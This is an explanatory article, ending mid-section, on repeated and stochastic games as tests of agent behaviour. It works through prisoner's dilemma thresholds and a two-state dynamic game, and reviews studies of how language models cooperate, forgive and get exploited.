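# Repeated and stochastic games as tests of agent behaviour: what changes when payoffs depend on earlier play

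## What are matrix games, repeated games and stochastic games?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each party gets depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A game describes such a situation by specifying who the players are, what each can do, and what each gets from every combination of choices. Economists, biologists and computer scientists mostly use games to explain or predict behaviour. A game can also serve as a test, in which a researcher has an agent (such as a person or a computer program) play the game, records what it does, and infers something about its abilities or dispositions.

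Most such tests use one fixed table of payoffs, which the players face once or many times. In a fishery, however, earlier choices change later payoffs, because what a boat can catch this year depends on how many fish the fleet left last year. Lloyd Shapley published a model of such situations in 1953. *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game.

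### One round, one table

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard starting point. Two players choose at the same moment between cooperating and defecting, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses the customary numbers, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
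|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating and defecting are the players' actions. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player, all things considered. In experiments it is usually an amount of money or points, which may not capture everything the player cares about. A matrix game is a game in which the players choose simultaneously and a fixed table gives their payoffs. When a matrix game is one round of a longer game, game theorists call it the stage game.

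If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives the higher payoff in both cases, so it is a dominant action, meaning the best choice whatever the other player does. The table is symmetric, so defecting is also dominant for the column player. Two players who follow their own interest therefore get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

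A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory experiments by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), uses T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R for the reward from joint cooperation, P for the punishment of joint defection and S for the sucker's payoff of cooperating alone. Any table with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers often add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Here, 2R is 6 and T + S is 5.

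Many games have no dominant action. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag, a hunter who hunts it alone gets 1, and anyone who hunts a hare gets 3. Each hunter's best choice depends on what the other does, and the game has two equilibria in which neither randomises, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares. Other games have an equilibrium only if the players choose at random with the right probabilities. All these games have an equilibrium, but some have more than one, so equilibrium does not always give a single prediction.

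### The same table, over and over

In a repeated game, the same players play the same stage game round after round. In the simplest version, each player sees everyone's choices before the next round starts. The record of all past choices is the history, and a strategy specifies what a player will do after every possible history. A round of the prisoner's dilemma can end in four ways, so there are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible histories after five rounds, and a strategy specifies an action for each.

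Many strategies are easy to describe. A player using "always defect" defects whatever the history. A player using a trigger strategy cooperates until somebody defects, then switches to a punishment. The harshest punishment is to defect for ever.

To compare strategies, players need a way to add up payoffs that arrive at different times. They can do this with a discount factor, usually written δ, which is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to the present one. A payoff two rounds away therefore counts δ² as much as a payoff now. The discount factor can represent patience, but experimenters mostly treat it as the chance that the game will continue. In a method that Dal Bó and Fréchette trace to Roth and Murnighan in 1978, the game continues after each round with a probability known to the players, and this probability serves as δ. If players have a 75%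 chance of reaching a payoff, it is worth, on average, 75% of its face value.

Vespa and Wilson (2017), in *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games*, did this by rolling a 100-sided die after every round. The first roll above 75 marked the last round that counted for payment, which gives four paid rounds on average. To collect enough choices from everyone, they had participants play at least five rounds and told them only after the fifth whether an earlier roll had already ended the paid part. The two readings of δ are strictly equivalent only for players who care about their average winnings and not about risk. One complete play of a game is a run, which economists tend to call a "supergame".

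With a discount factor δ, the value of an action is the payoff now plus δ times the continuation value, which is the expected discounted payoff from the next round onwards. Suppose δ is 0.75 and the other player uses the harshest trigger strategy. If both cooperate throughout, the continuation value is 3 + 0.75 × 3 + 0.75² × 3 + ... = 3/(1 − 0.75) = 12. After a defection, the most the player can get is 1 per round, so the continuation value falls to 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4. Cooperating now is therefore worth 3 + 0.75 × 12 = 12, while defecting is worth only 5 + 0.75 × 4 = 8, even though it gives a higher payoff in the current round.

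### A table that can change

A stochastic game adds a state, which consists of the facts about the environment that determine present payoffs and future possibilities, such as the size of a fish stock. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) describes each state as having its own matrix game, with the players' joint choice moving them from one matrix to another.

Vespa and Wilson built about the smallest possible example. Their game has two states, Low and High, and each is a prisoner's dilemma:

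| Choices (row, column) | Payoffs in Low | Payoffs in High |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 100, 100 | 200, 200 |
| Row cooperates, column defects | 30, 125 | 130, 280 |
| Row defects, column cooperates | 125, 30 | 280, 130 |
| Both defect | 60, 60 | 190, 190 |

Play begins in Low. It moves to High only if both players cooperate, and it returns to Low only if both defect in High. This transition rule determines the next state from the current state and the players' choices.

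The general definition, in nearly the notation of Vespa and Wilson (2019), in *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games*, has six ingredients:

- players, numbered i = 1, …, n;
- a set of states, with a starting state s₁;
- a set of actions for each player, where a stands for the combination of everyone's actions in a round;
- a payoff uᵢ(a, s) for each player i, which depends on the actions and on the state;
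- a transition rule ψ(a, s), which gives the next state or, where chance plays a part, the probability of each possible next state;
- a discount factor δ.

In each round the players observe the state, choose at the same time, and collect their payoffs; then the transition rule produces the next state. Over a whole run, with a₁, a₂, a₃ for the combinations of actions in successive rounds and s₁, s₂, s₃ for the states, player i's total is

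Vᵢ = uᵢ(a₁, s₁) + δuᵢ(a₂, s₂) + δ²uᵢ(a₃, s₃) + …

If the game involves chance, players compare the expected value of this sum. Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* that the term "stochastic game" also covers games whose transitions are fully deterministic, like the one above. Economists often call stochastic games "dynamic games", and computer scientists often call them "Markov games".

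Repeated games and Markov decision processes are both special cases of this definition. If there is only one state, ψ always returns that state, uᵢ(a, s) reduces to uᵢ(a), and the result is a repeated game. If there is only one player, the result is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent making a sequence of choices in a changing environment. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of an agent in a corridor of three cells. The agent tries to step left or right, each attempt fails one time in five, and the agent earns a reward of 1 on reaching the last cell. The agent's position is the state, and the chance of failure is part of the transition rule. Since there are no other players to react to, the only difficulty is planning.

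"State" can also refer to a player's strategy. A player using a trigger strategy is said to be in a cooperative or a punishing state, which Vespa and Wilson (2017) distinguish from the state of the game. The punishing state exists only in the player's plan, whereas the fish stock would be the same size even if every player forgot the past. Drawing this line in an arbitrary game takes some care, but as a rough test, a fact about the past belongs to the state of the game if it still directly affects payoffs or the available actions.

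### Two ways the past can matter

Earlier choices can affect later payoffs by changing how other players act or by changing the environment. A player who saw a defection may stop cooperating, for example, and a player who took too many fish last year finds fewer this year even if the other players don't react.

In the plain prisoner's dilemma, the payoff table never changes, and a trigger strategy sustains cooperation through fear of punishment alone. Vespa and Wilson's two-state game can show the opposite case, where cooperating is worthwhile only because it changes the table. A partner might cooperate in Low and defect in High regardless of what anyone did before, so that there is no punishment to fear. In a single round of Low, defecting is dominant: 125 beats 100, and 60 beats 30. Yet if both players follow the partner's pattern, they alternate between 100 in Low and 190 in High. With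 δ at 0.75, that stream is worth about 554 starting in Low and about 606 starting in High. A player who cooperates in Low moves the game to High and gets 100 + 0.75 × 606, or about 554. One who defects once and then returns to the pattern gets 125 but stays in Low, for a total of 125 + 0.75 × 554, or about 541.

Hilbe and colleagues studied games in which both mechanisms discourage defection. They wrote that defectors "lose out twice" because reciprocating partners cooperate less with them and the whole group moves to a less valuable game.

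The state of a stochastic game can change without the players' choices affecting it. In one version of their 2019 experiment, Vespa and Wilson let chance pick High or Low with equal probability in every round after the first, so the payoff table varied regardless of what the players had done. A transition rule like this is called exogenous, while a rule that makes the next state depend on players' choices is endogenous.

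| Game | Can past choices matter through reactions? | Can they matter through the environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix game played once | No | No |
| Repeated game | Yes | No |
| Stochastic game, exogenous transition rule | Yes | No |
| One player, endogenous transition rule | No | Yes |
| Stochastic game, endogenous transition rule | Yes | Yes |

### Equilibrium over many rounds

The two routes correspond to two kinds of strategy. A Markov strategy depends only on the current state, not on how play reached it. Without randomisation, a player in the two-state game has four Markov strategies, one for each way of assigning "cooperate" or "defect" to Low and High. A history-dependent strategy also depends on players' earlier actions, and there are infinitely many such strategies.

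Nash equilibrium is too weak a standard for long games because it can rest on a threat that a player would not want to carry out. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, give the usual stronger standard, subgame-perfect equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody can gain by deviating after any history, including histories that the strategies would never produce. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which every player uses a Markov strategy.

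The two-state game has only one symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium, in which both players cooperate in Low and defect in High. An ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma has only one state, and its only Markov perfect equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round. Players can cooperate in equilibrium in that game only if their strategies depend on earlier rounds.

### A game as a test

*Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* (2004) describes games that social scientists can use as measuring instruments. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. By this definition, a game score, such as the share of rounds in which an agent cooperates, is evidence about a trait only if agents with and without the trait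 would play differently.

One can often check this on paper before anyone plays. Suppose the trait is concern for the other player and the game is the one in the first table above. Someone who values the partner's payoff as much as their own adds the two numbers in each cell. Against a cooperator, that gives 6 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Against a defector, it gives 5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Cooperation is therefore dominant for this player, whereas a selfish player's dominant strategy is to defect, so even a single round separates them.

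Now suppose the trait is patience. In a single round, patient and impatient selfish players both defect, because no later rounds follow. Repetition can separate them, given the right partner. Against the harshest trigger strategy, a player who weighs the next round at 0.75 gets 12 for cooperating and 8 for defecting, and so does better to cooperate. A player who weighs it at 0.4 gets 5 for cooperating and about 5.7 for defecting, and so defects. Against a partner who always defects, both players defect from the first round if they know whom they face. Whether the same table tests patience therefore depends on the opponent.

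Repetition also makes it harder to tell why a player cooperates. Against the trigger strategy, a selfish but patient player and a generous one may both cooperate in every round and so get the same score. Garrido-Merchán raises a similar concern about programs that learn by trial and error. He argues that the amount of past play a program can remember and its discount factor affect the reported cooperation rate at least as much as the learning method that researchers meant to compare.

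Some differences in scores have nothing to do with strategy. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs (2026)*, which covers 1,855 games played by language models, had to correct its first release against the models' raw answers. It concludes that valid measurement is harder than ranking the models. It warns that models with hidden reasoning are especially at risk of being mis-scored, because they may use up their text allowance without any visible sign. If a model runs out before stating a move and the scoring program records one anyway, the score reflects the length limit.

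## What can a game with a fixed payoff table show about an agent?

### One round

A single round of a matrix game yields one choice, and what a researcher can infer from it depends on the table. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player and one who values the partner's payoff as highly as their own have different dominant actions, so one round separates them. It doesn't show which of two incentives led the selfish player to defect. Defecting against a cooperator pays 5 instead of 3, an incentive that Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, calls greed. Defecting against a defector pays 1 instead of 0, which Puelma Touzel calls fear. Other tables contain only one of these incentives:

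| | No greed (T < R) | Greed (T > R) |
|---|---|---|
| **No fear (P < S)** | No dilemma | Chicken |
| **Fear (P > S)** | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |

In chicken, two drivers reach a crossing at the same moment. Each does best by going while the other stops, and both do worst if both go. An agent that hunts the hare in the stag hunt but stops at the crossing plays like someone afraid of being let down, while one that hunts the stag but goes at the crossing plays like someone looking for an advantage. Neither game has a dominant action, so the choice also depends on what the agent expects the other player to do.

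Some tables test how many steps of reasoning an agent carries out. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise, the seller who named the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns it minus $2. Naming $5 is never better than naming $4, and is sometimes worse. Once both sellers have ruled out $5, the same argument rules out $4, and then $3. Two selfish sellers who reason this way, and expect the same of each other, each earn $2, when both could have earned $5.

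*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on this game and three others: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a trust game. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. In a single round, the newer models nearly always chose the selfish action in all four games. The oldest model, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its money about 80% of the time. People cooperate in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026).

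Tewolde and colleagues instructed every model to maximise its own points, so the selfish aim came from the prompt. The result shows that the models can find the selfish solution, even when it takes several steps of elimination, but it is not evidence that the models are selfish. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) show how much the instruction matters in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. With a neutral description of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all five of their models mostly cooperated. Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" made three of them defect almost always.

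### The folk theorem

Selfish players can have a reason to cooperate when they will meet again. Tewolde and colleagues prove a simple version of this result, which is known as the folk theorem. If a combination of actions gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game does, and the discount factor δ is high enough, then the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the players choose that combination in every round. Stronger versions cover almost any average payoffs that the table allows, provided each player gets more than the others could limit them to.

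The proof uses the harshest trigger strategy, permanent defection after any defection, which is known as grim trigger. In the prisoner's dilemma, with T, R, P and S as before, a player facing grim trigger compares two streams of payoffs:

- cooperating throughout gives R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ);
- defecting now gives T, and then at best P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if

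R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold discount factor is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so in the earlier example the player with a discount factor of 0.75 cooperated and the one with 0.4 defected. The threat is also credible because once both players have switched to defecting forever, neither can gain by cooperating alone. The strategies therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

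The sucker's payoff S doesn't appear in the condition, because a player facing grim trigger never receives it under either plan. It still matters to someone who is unsure whether the partner will start by cooperating. Multiplying every payoff by the same number also leaves the threshold unchanged, so a player who cared only about the expected total would have no reason to change their play. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, multiplied one prisoner's dilemma table by 0.1, 1 and 10, and report that the models' cooperation depended on the size of the payoffs.

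The folk theorem also makes cooperation rates harder to interpret. Defecting in every round is an equilibrium however patient the players are, so when the discount factor is above the threshold, a pair that always cooperates and a pair that always defects may both be playing rationally. Below the threshold, no equilibrium has both players cooperating in every round. A researcher therefore learns more by varying the discount factor or the payoffs to approach or cross the threshold than by running many games at one setting.

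Pal and colleagues told models that the game would end after each round with a probability of 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. These correspond to discount factors from 0.99 down to 0.5, the threshold for sustaining cooperation between selfish players. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the probability of ending rose, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B did not adjust. Llama had no need to, because it played grim trigger, which is an equilibrium at all four settings. Claude's strategy was not an equilibrium at any of them. Tewolde and colleagues also found that changing the discount factor made little difference, but they tried only 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. These are all above their table's threshold of 0.5, so selfish, patient players could have cooperated at every setting.

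In another experiment, Pal and colleagues set the payoffs at 10 for joint cooperation, x for joint defection, 10 + x for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. The threshold is then x/10. As x rose from 0 to 10, GPT-5 moved from a forgiving strategy to nearly constant defection, whereas Claude kept the same strategy until x reached 10.

### Known last rounds

All this assumes that the players don't know when the game will end. If they know that round ten is the last, defecting in that round is dominant, as in a one-shot game. Selfish players who foresee this have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same argument, called backward induction, applies in turn to every earlier round.

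The last round is useful to a tester because cooperation there cannot be an attempt to earn future cooperation. Affonso ran 25 models through 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In that game, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at least 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 began at about 100% and still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds, according to figures Affonso cites. Averaged over all ten rounds, the cooperation rates of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are fairly close, at 56% and 72%.

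### Reciprocity, forgiveness and exploitability

Repetition also lets a researcher see how an agent responds to what its partner did. The simplest way to describe this response is as a memory-one strategy, which depends only on the previous round. It consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

Pal and colleagues measured these probabilities directly. Instead of waiting for each situation to come up in play, they described it to the model and asked for its next move, 50 times per situation. They used neutral labels for the two actions and the customary payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table gives the number of times, out of 50, that four of the models cooperated:

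| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After being exploited | After exploiting the partner | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

GPT-4o's strategy is grim trigger, which never cooperates again after a defection. Claude's is Forgiver, which retaliates once and then offers peace. Llama's is a generous form of tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move. Apart from Gemini's occasional defection in the first round, any of these models would cooperate in every round against a copy of itself, and the scores would be identical. The models differ only after a defection, so a researcher who wants to measure forgiveness has to supply one, either by describing it, as here, or by providing a partner who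 defects.

Knowing the whole strategy also lets one calculate how exploitable it is without running more games. A player who always defects against Forgiver scores 5 in the first round. Forgiver retaliates, so the defector scores 1 in the next round, and after that round of joint defection Forgiver cooperates again. The defector's scores keep alternating between 5 and 1, for an average of 3 per round, the same as for cooperation. Because the 5 comes first, even slight discounting makes defection the better choice. This is why Claude's strategy is an equilibrium in an endless game without discounting but not when the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round.

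In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two earlier OpenAI models, all now several generations old. The models first played 144 different two-player, two-action games for ten rounds each. GPT-4 scored highest, with 85% of the points it could have earned if both players had done whatever was best for it. The researchers then paired models with simple programs. When one program defected in the first round of a prisoner's dilemma paying 10, 8, 5 and 0, then cooperated from then on, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again.

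Akata and colleagues call GPT-4's play unforgiving, and it persisted when they changed the labels, the order of the options and the cover story. But a player who had forgiven the partner and only wanted points would have done the same, because defecting against a reliable cooperator earns 10 points per round instead of 8. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect only once, it defected in every round. When they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it went back to cooperating. The game measured a refusal to resume cooperation, which could have come from resentment-like retaliation or from exploitation.

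GPT-4 showed a clearer weakness in a coordination game called the battle of the sexes. Two players want to choose the same event but prefer different ones, so matching gives one player 10 points and the other 7, and failing to match gives both nothing. People often solve this by taking turns. Against a program that alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite and so matched only half the time, which lowered its own score. Yet it could see the pattern, because when asked, it predicted the program's moves correctly from round five onwards. Having it state a prediction before each move made it start alternating. In an experiment with 195 people, this prompt also helped people and GPT-4 coordinate more successfully.

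A single score can hide the opposite problem, an agent that cooperates with anyone. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested five small open models against programs that were either generous or extortionate. Each program cooperated with a probability that depended on the last round. The generous programs' probabilities sustained mutual cooperation, and the extortionate ones' took advantage of partners who cooperated. Matches lasted 30 rounds, with 50 matches per program. The researchers calculated two differences:

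- the cooperation rate with generous programs minus the rate with extortionate ones;
- the cooperation rate after both had cooperated minus the rate after the model had been exploited.

An agent that reciprocates should score well above zero on both measures. The three models that reason at length before answering averaged +0.29 and +0.49, while the two ordinary chat models averaged −0.03 and −0.07. One of the chat models, Llama 3.1 8B, cooperated more after being exploited than after mutual cooperation.

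Individual models varied considerably. Of the three reasoning models, Qwen3-8B scored +0.53 on the first measure and Olmo-3-7B only +0.02, so it would be too strong to conclude that reasoning models reciprocate. Qwen's written reasoning also contained a mistake. It calculated that if the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 3p and defecting yields 4p + 1, so defecting is better. That is right for one round but ignores the other 29. Reminding Qwen that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total raised its score from +0.53 to +0.80.

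These measures depend on which opponents researchers choose, and a larger set of opponents shows more of an agent's behaviour. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) entered models in a tournament with 240 established strategies. The models did about as well as the best of these strategies, and adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent switched strategy halfway through.

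### The same table with changing partners

Because the payoffs stay fixed, a researcher can change something else about the game and attribute any difference in play to that. Tewolde and colleagues did this with partners. In one condition, a model played the same partner throughout. In another, it met a new partner each round and saw a record of that partner's recent moves. In a third, the record also covered the moves of the partner's earlier partners, and so on. The discount factor was 0.8 and each record went back three rounds. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 the payoff if everyone cooperates, the averages over the four games were:

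| Condition | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One round | 0.07 |
| Same partner | 0.59 |
| Changing partners, short record | 0.32 |
| Changing partners, record with more context | 0.23 |

The same theorem that covers repeated play with one partner shows that cooperation can also be an equilibrium with changing partners, if the records are good enough and the players patient enough. A lack of equilibria therefore doesn't explain the missing cooperation. The models seem to have had trouble using the records. With changing partners, they cooperated less with someone who had cooperated in the last round than with someone who had no record yet.

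A general "cooperation rate" may mean little, because the scores behind the 0.59 average vary widely by game. Rescaling the published averages gives about 0.89 in the trust game and 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma, but only 0.36 in the traveller's dilemma and 0.33 in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models do well in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is simple or because it appears so often in their training text. But the models cooperated even more in the trust game, which was an unusual variant, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

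### Altered tables

One can test for recognition by changing a famous game slightly. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did so with models from 2024 and 2025. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, they kept the payoffs but renamed the actions "stag" and "hare". In another, they kept the names "cooperate" and "defect" but used stag-hunt payoffs:

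| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Original: cooperate** | 4 | 1 |
| **Original: defect** | 6 | 2 |
| **Altered: cooperate** | 6 | 1 |
| **Altered: defect** | 4 | 2 |

An agent that recites what it has read about the prisoner's dilemma would defect under both payoff tables. If it looked at the payoffs instead, it would notice that cooperating is better in the altered table whenever the partner cooperates with probability above one third.

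Renaming the actions made little difference to the stronger models, though Mistral Large became erratic. Changing the payoffs had a greater effect. Many models correctly moved towards cooperation, some only after several rounds. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 often stuck with the safe action and gave up points. That looks like reliance on a familiar template, but excessive caution would lead to the same choices.

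Georgousis and colleagues also tripled the stakes when rock meets paper in rock-paper-scissors. The equilibrium then is to choose scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each, but many models kept choosing the three actions about equally often, which is the equilibrium of the ordinary game. The researchers count a shift towards actions with higher rewards as a sign of adaptation, yet paper, the only action that can win the tripled prize, should become rarer. When a model plays a copy of itself, scores can't show whether it has adapted, because one player's gain is the other's loss and the pair always averages zero.

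Neutral labels are a weaker precaution than altered payoffs. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with letters, as did Pal and colleagues, but both studies kept the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, probably the most common in the literature on the prisoner's dilemma.

### The case against fixed tables

The main argument against using fixed tables as tests can be set out in four steps:

1. In a repeated game, the actions and payoffs available in the next round are the same whatever the players have done.
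2. Investing, depleting a resource, letting it recover and doing irreversible harm all involve changing what is available later.
3. A test measures a trait only if differences in the trait cause differences in the results.
4. Repeated games therefore cannot measure how an agent invests, depletes, restores or avoids irreversible harm.

The claim about repeated games is true by definition. Puelma Touzel makes this explicit by writing a matrix game as a Markov game in which rewards don't depend on the state and the state doesn't depend on the players' actions. The claim about validity is Borsboom and colleagues' criterion. The definition of investment and depletion is easier to dispute, because a partner's willingness to cooperate is rather like a resource that an agent can build up, use up and sometimes restore, although a single defection against grim trigger destroys it permanently.

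This objection is partly right. If the partner is a program with a fixed strategy, the agent faces a changing environment whose state is the program's internal state. Such a game can test whether an agent gives up a gain now to avoid a permanent loss. But the loss comes entirely from how the partner behaves. Two players who have defected for a hundred rounds can both cooperate in the next one and get 3 each, exactly as in the first round. Against a partner who cooperates unconditionally, an agent can defect for ever and lose nothing. In a fishery, by contrast, overfishing shrinks the stock even if the partner tolerates it, and the partner's forgiveness doesn't restore the fish. Fixed tables can therefore test how an agent manages a relationship, but not how it manages anything else the players share.

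Another complaint is that the player faces the same problem in every round, so long games yield little more than short ones. This is often true in practice. In experiments by Georgousis and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 scored exactly 64 points over 16 rounds against copies of themselves, which means both sides cooperated every time. The last fourteen or so rounds added almost nothing. However, the history of play can vary while the payoffs stay the same. A player that remembers one round can face five different situations, and one that remembers two can face 21. Partners that occasionally defect will produce many of them. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that the amount of history included in the prompt can also change how Llama 2 plays.

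Among fixed payoff tables, only famous ones raise the worry that a model will recognise the game, and a researcher can quickly invent a new one. Games with a changing state can be famous too. A model trained on text about overfishing may recognise a fishery game as readily as a prisoner's dilemma.

### The case for fixed tables

In a small matrix game, one can work out every equilibrium and know before testing what each kind of player would do. Pal and colleagues could check whether a memory-one strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma was an equilibrium and calculate the range of payoffs against any possible opponent, including ones no one has run.

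A tester can also cover the whole set of small games. There are only 144 two-player, two-action games if one considers just how each player ranks the four outcomes, without ties, and ignores the names of the actions. Testing them takes little computation. Akata and colleagues needed only a single token, roughly one word, for each move, and Affonso collected 826,990 decisions. This makes it easier to repeat the measurements with each release, which is necessary because results go out of date quickly. In Affonso's data, the cooperation rate of Google's models rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash.

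Agents' play can be compared with decades of experiments on people, and the match can be close. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduced average human behaviour across a grid of games without being told to play particular characters. The study then used the models to predict behaviour in games outside the grid. Human baselines taken from separate studies need more caution, because people playing for money under one set of payoffs and models playing for points under another aren't doing quite the same task.

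The main advantage of simple tables is that a given result has few possible explanations. A selfish player does best by defecting in a known last round whatever the partner does, so a wrong guess about the partner cannot explain a failure to defect. When Pal and colleagues told their five models that a game would last exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected at the end.

Two explanations remain: a model may value cooperation for its own sake, or it may not have noticed that the last round is different. Affonso leans towards the first for the Claude models but says the experiment can't rule out the second. Another inexpensive run, with the same model told to maximise its own points, could help decide between them by showing whether it then defects in round ten. Tewolde and colleagues ran a similar test with one-round games. Under that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a close relative of the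 models that cooperated to the end, nearly always defected.

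## What changes when today's choice sets tomorrow's payoffs?

The two-state game of Vespa and Wilson is small enough to solve by hand. Payoffs are in US cents, play starts in Low, and the discount factor is 0.75. Here are the payoffs again, with the state that follows each outcome:

| Choices | Payoffs in Low | Next state | Payoffs in High | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 100 each | High | 200 each | High |
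| One cooperates, one defects | 30 for the cooperator, 125 for the defector | Low | 130 for the cooperator, 280 for the defector | High |
| Both defect | 60 each | Low | 190 each | Low |

Vespa and Wilson suggest thinking of the state as a stock, such as the fish in a pond. A low stock recovers only if both players hold back, while a high stock can survive one greedy player but not two.

Defecting is dominant in each table taken alone. In Low, it raises a player's payoff by 25 against a cooperator and 30 against a defector, and in High it raises the payoff by 80 and 60. Two selfish players who looked only one round ahead would defect from the start and stay in Low, earning 60 each per round.

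### Cooperating without a threat

In the game's only symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium, both players cooperate in Low and defect in High, so play alternates between the two states.

It helps to turn discounted totals into averages. Multiplying a total by 1 − δ gives the constant payoff per round that would be worth the same. Let L and H be the average values of this pattern when play starts in Low and in High. Then

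L = (1 − δ) × 100 + δH

H = (1 − δ) × 190 + δL

Solving the two equations gives

L = (100 + 190δ)/(1 + δ) and H = (190 + 100δ)/(1 + δ).

With δ at 0.75, L is about 138.6 and H is about 151.4, which correspond to the earlier totals of 554 and 606. Checking one-round deviations is enough to confirm that the pattern is an equilibrium, because with discounting, a longer series of deviations can raise a player's payoff only if some single deviation does.

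- In Low, defecting once is worth about 135.2 (the earlier total of 541), which is less than 138.6.
- In High, a player who cooperates once gets 130 and keeps the game in High. That is worth 0.25 × 130 + 0.75 × 151.4, or about 146.1, which is less than 151.4.

Neither deviation pays, even though neither player would punish it.

How patient does a player have to be for this to work? Cooperating in Low is at least as good as defecting if

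(1 − δ) × 100 + δH ≥ (1 − δ) × 125 + δL,

or δ(H − L) ≥ 25(1 − δ). From the formulas above, H − L = 90(1 − δ)/(1 + δ), so the condition becomes 90δ/(1 + δ) ≥ 25, which rearranges to

δ ≥ 25/65 = 5/13, or about 0.385.

Defecting in High is better at any discount factor. Cooperating there lowers the current payoff by 60, and the benefit of staying in High, 90δ/(1 + δ), is always below 45.

In terms of the payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(P′ − T), where T and R are the temptation and reward in Low and P′ is the payoff for joint defection in High. For a repeated game with a fixed table, the corresponding threshold was (T − R)/(T − P). If the Low table never changed, grim trigger could sustain cooperation at any discount factor of at least (125 − 100)/(125 − 60), which also happens to be 5/13. The same degree of patience therefore supports cooperation in both games, although a player cooperates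 to avoid punishment in the repeated game and to reach a better table in the two-state game.

The result is sensitive to the payoff for joint defection in High, which players never receive in Low. When Vespa and Wilson lowered that payoff from 190 to 150 in their 2019 experiment, the threshold became 25/25 = 1, so no player who discounts the future at all would cooperate in Low without some threat of punishment. At a discount factor of 0.75, defecting once is worth slightly more than following the pattern (122.3 against 121.4).

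### What cooperation in Low is evidence of

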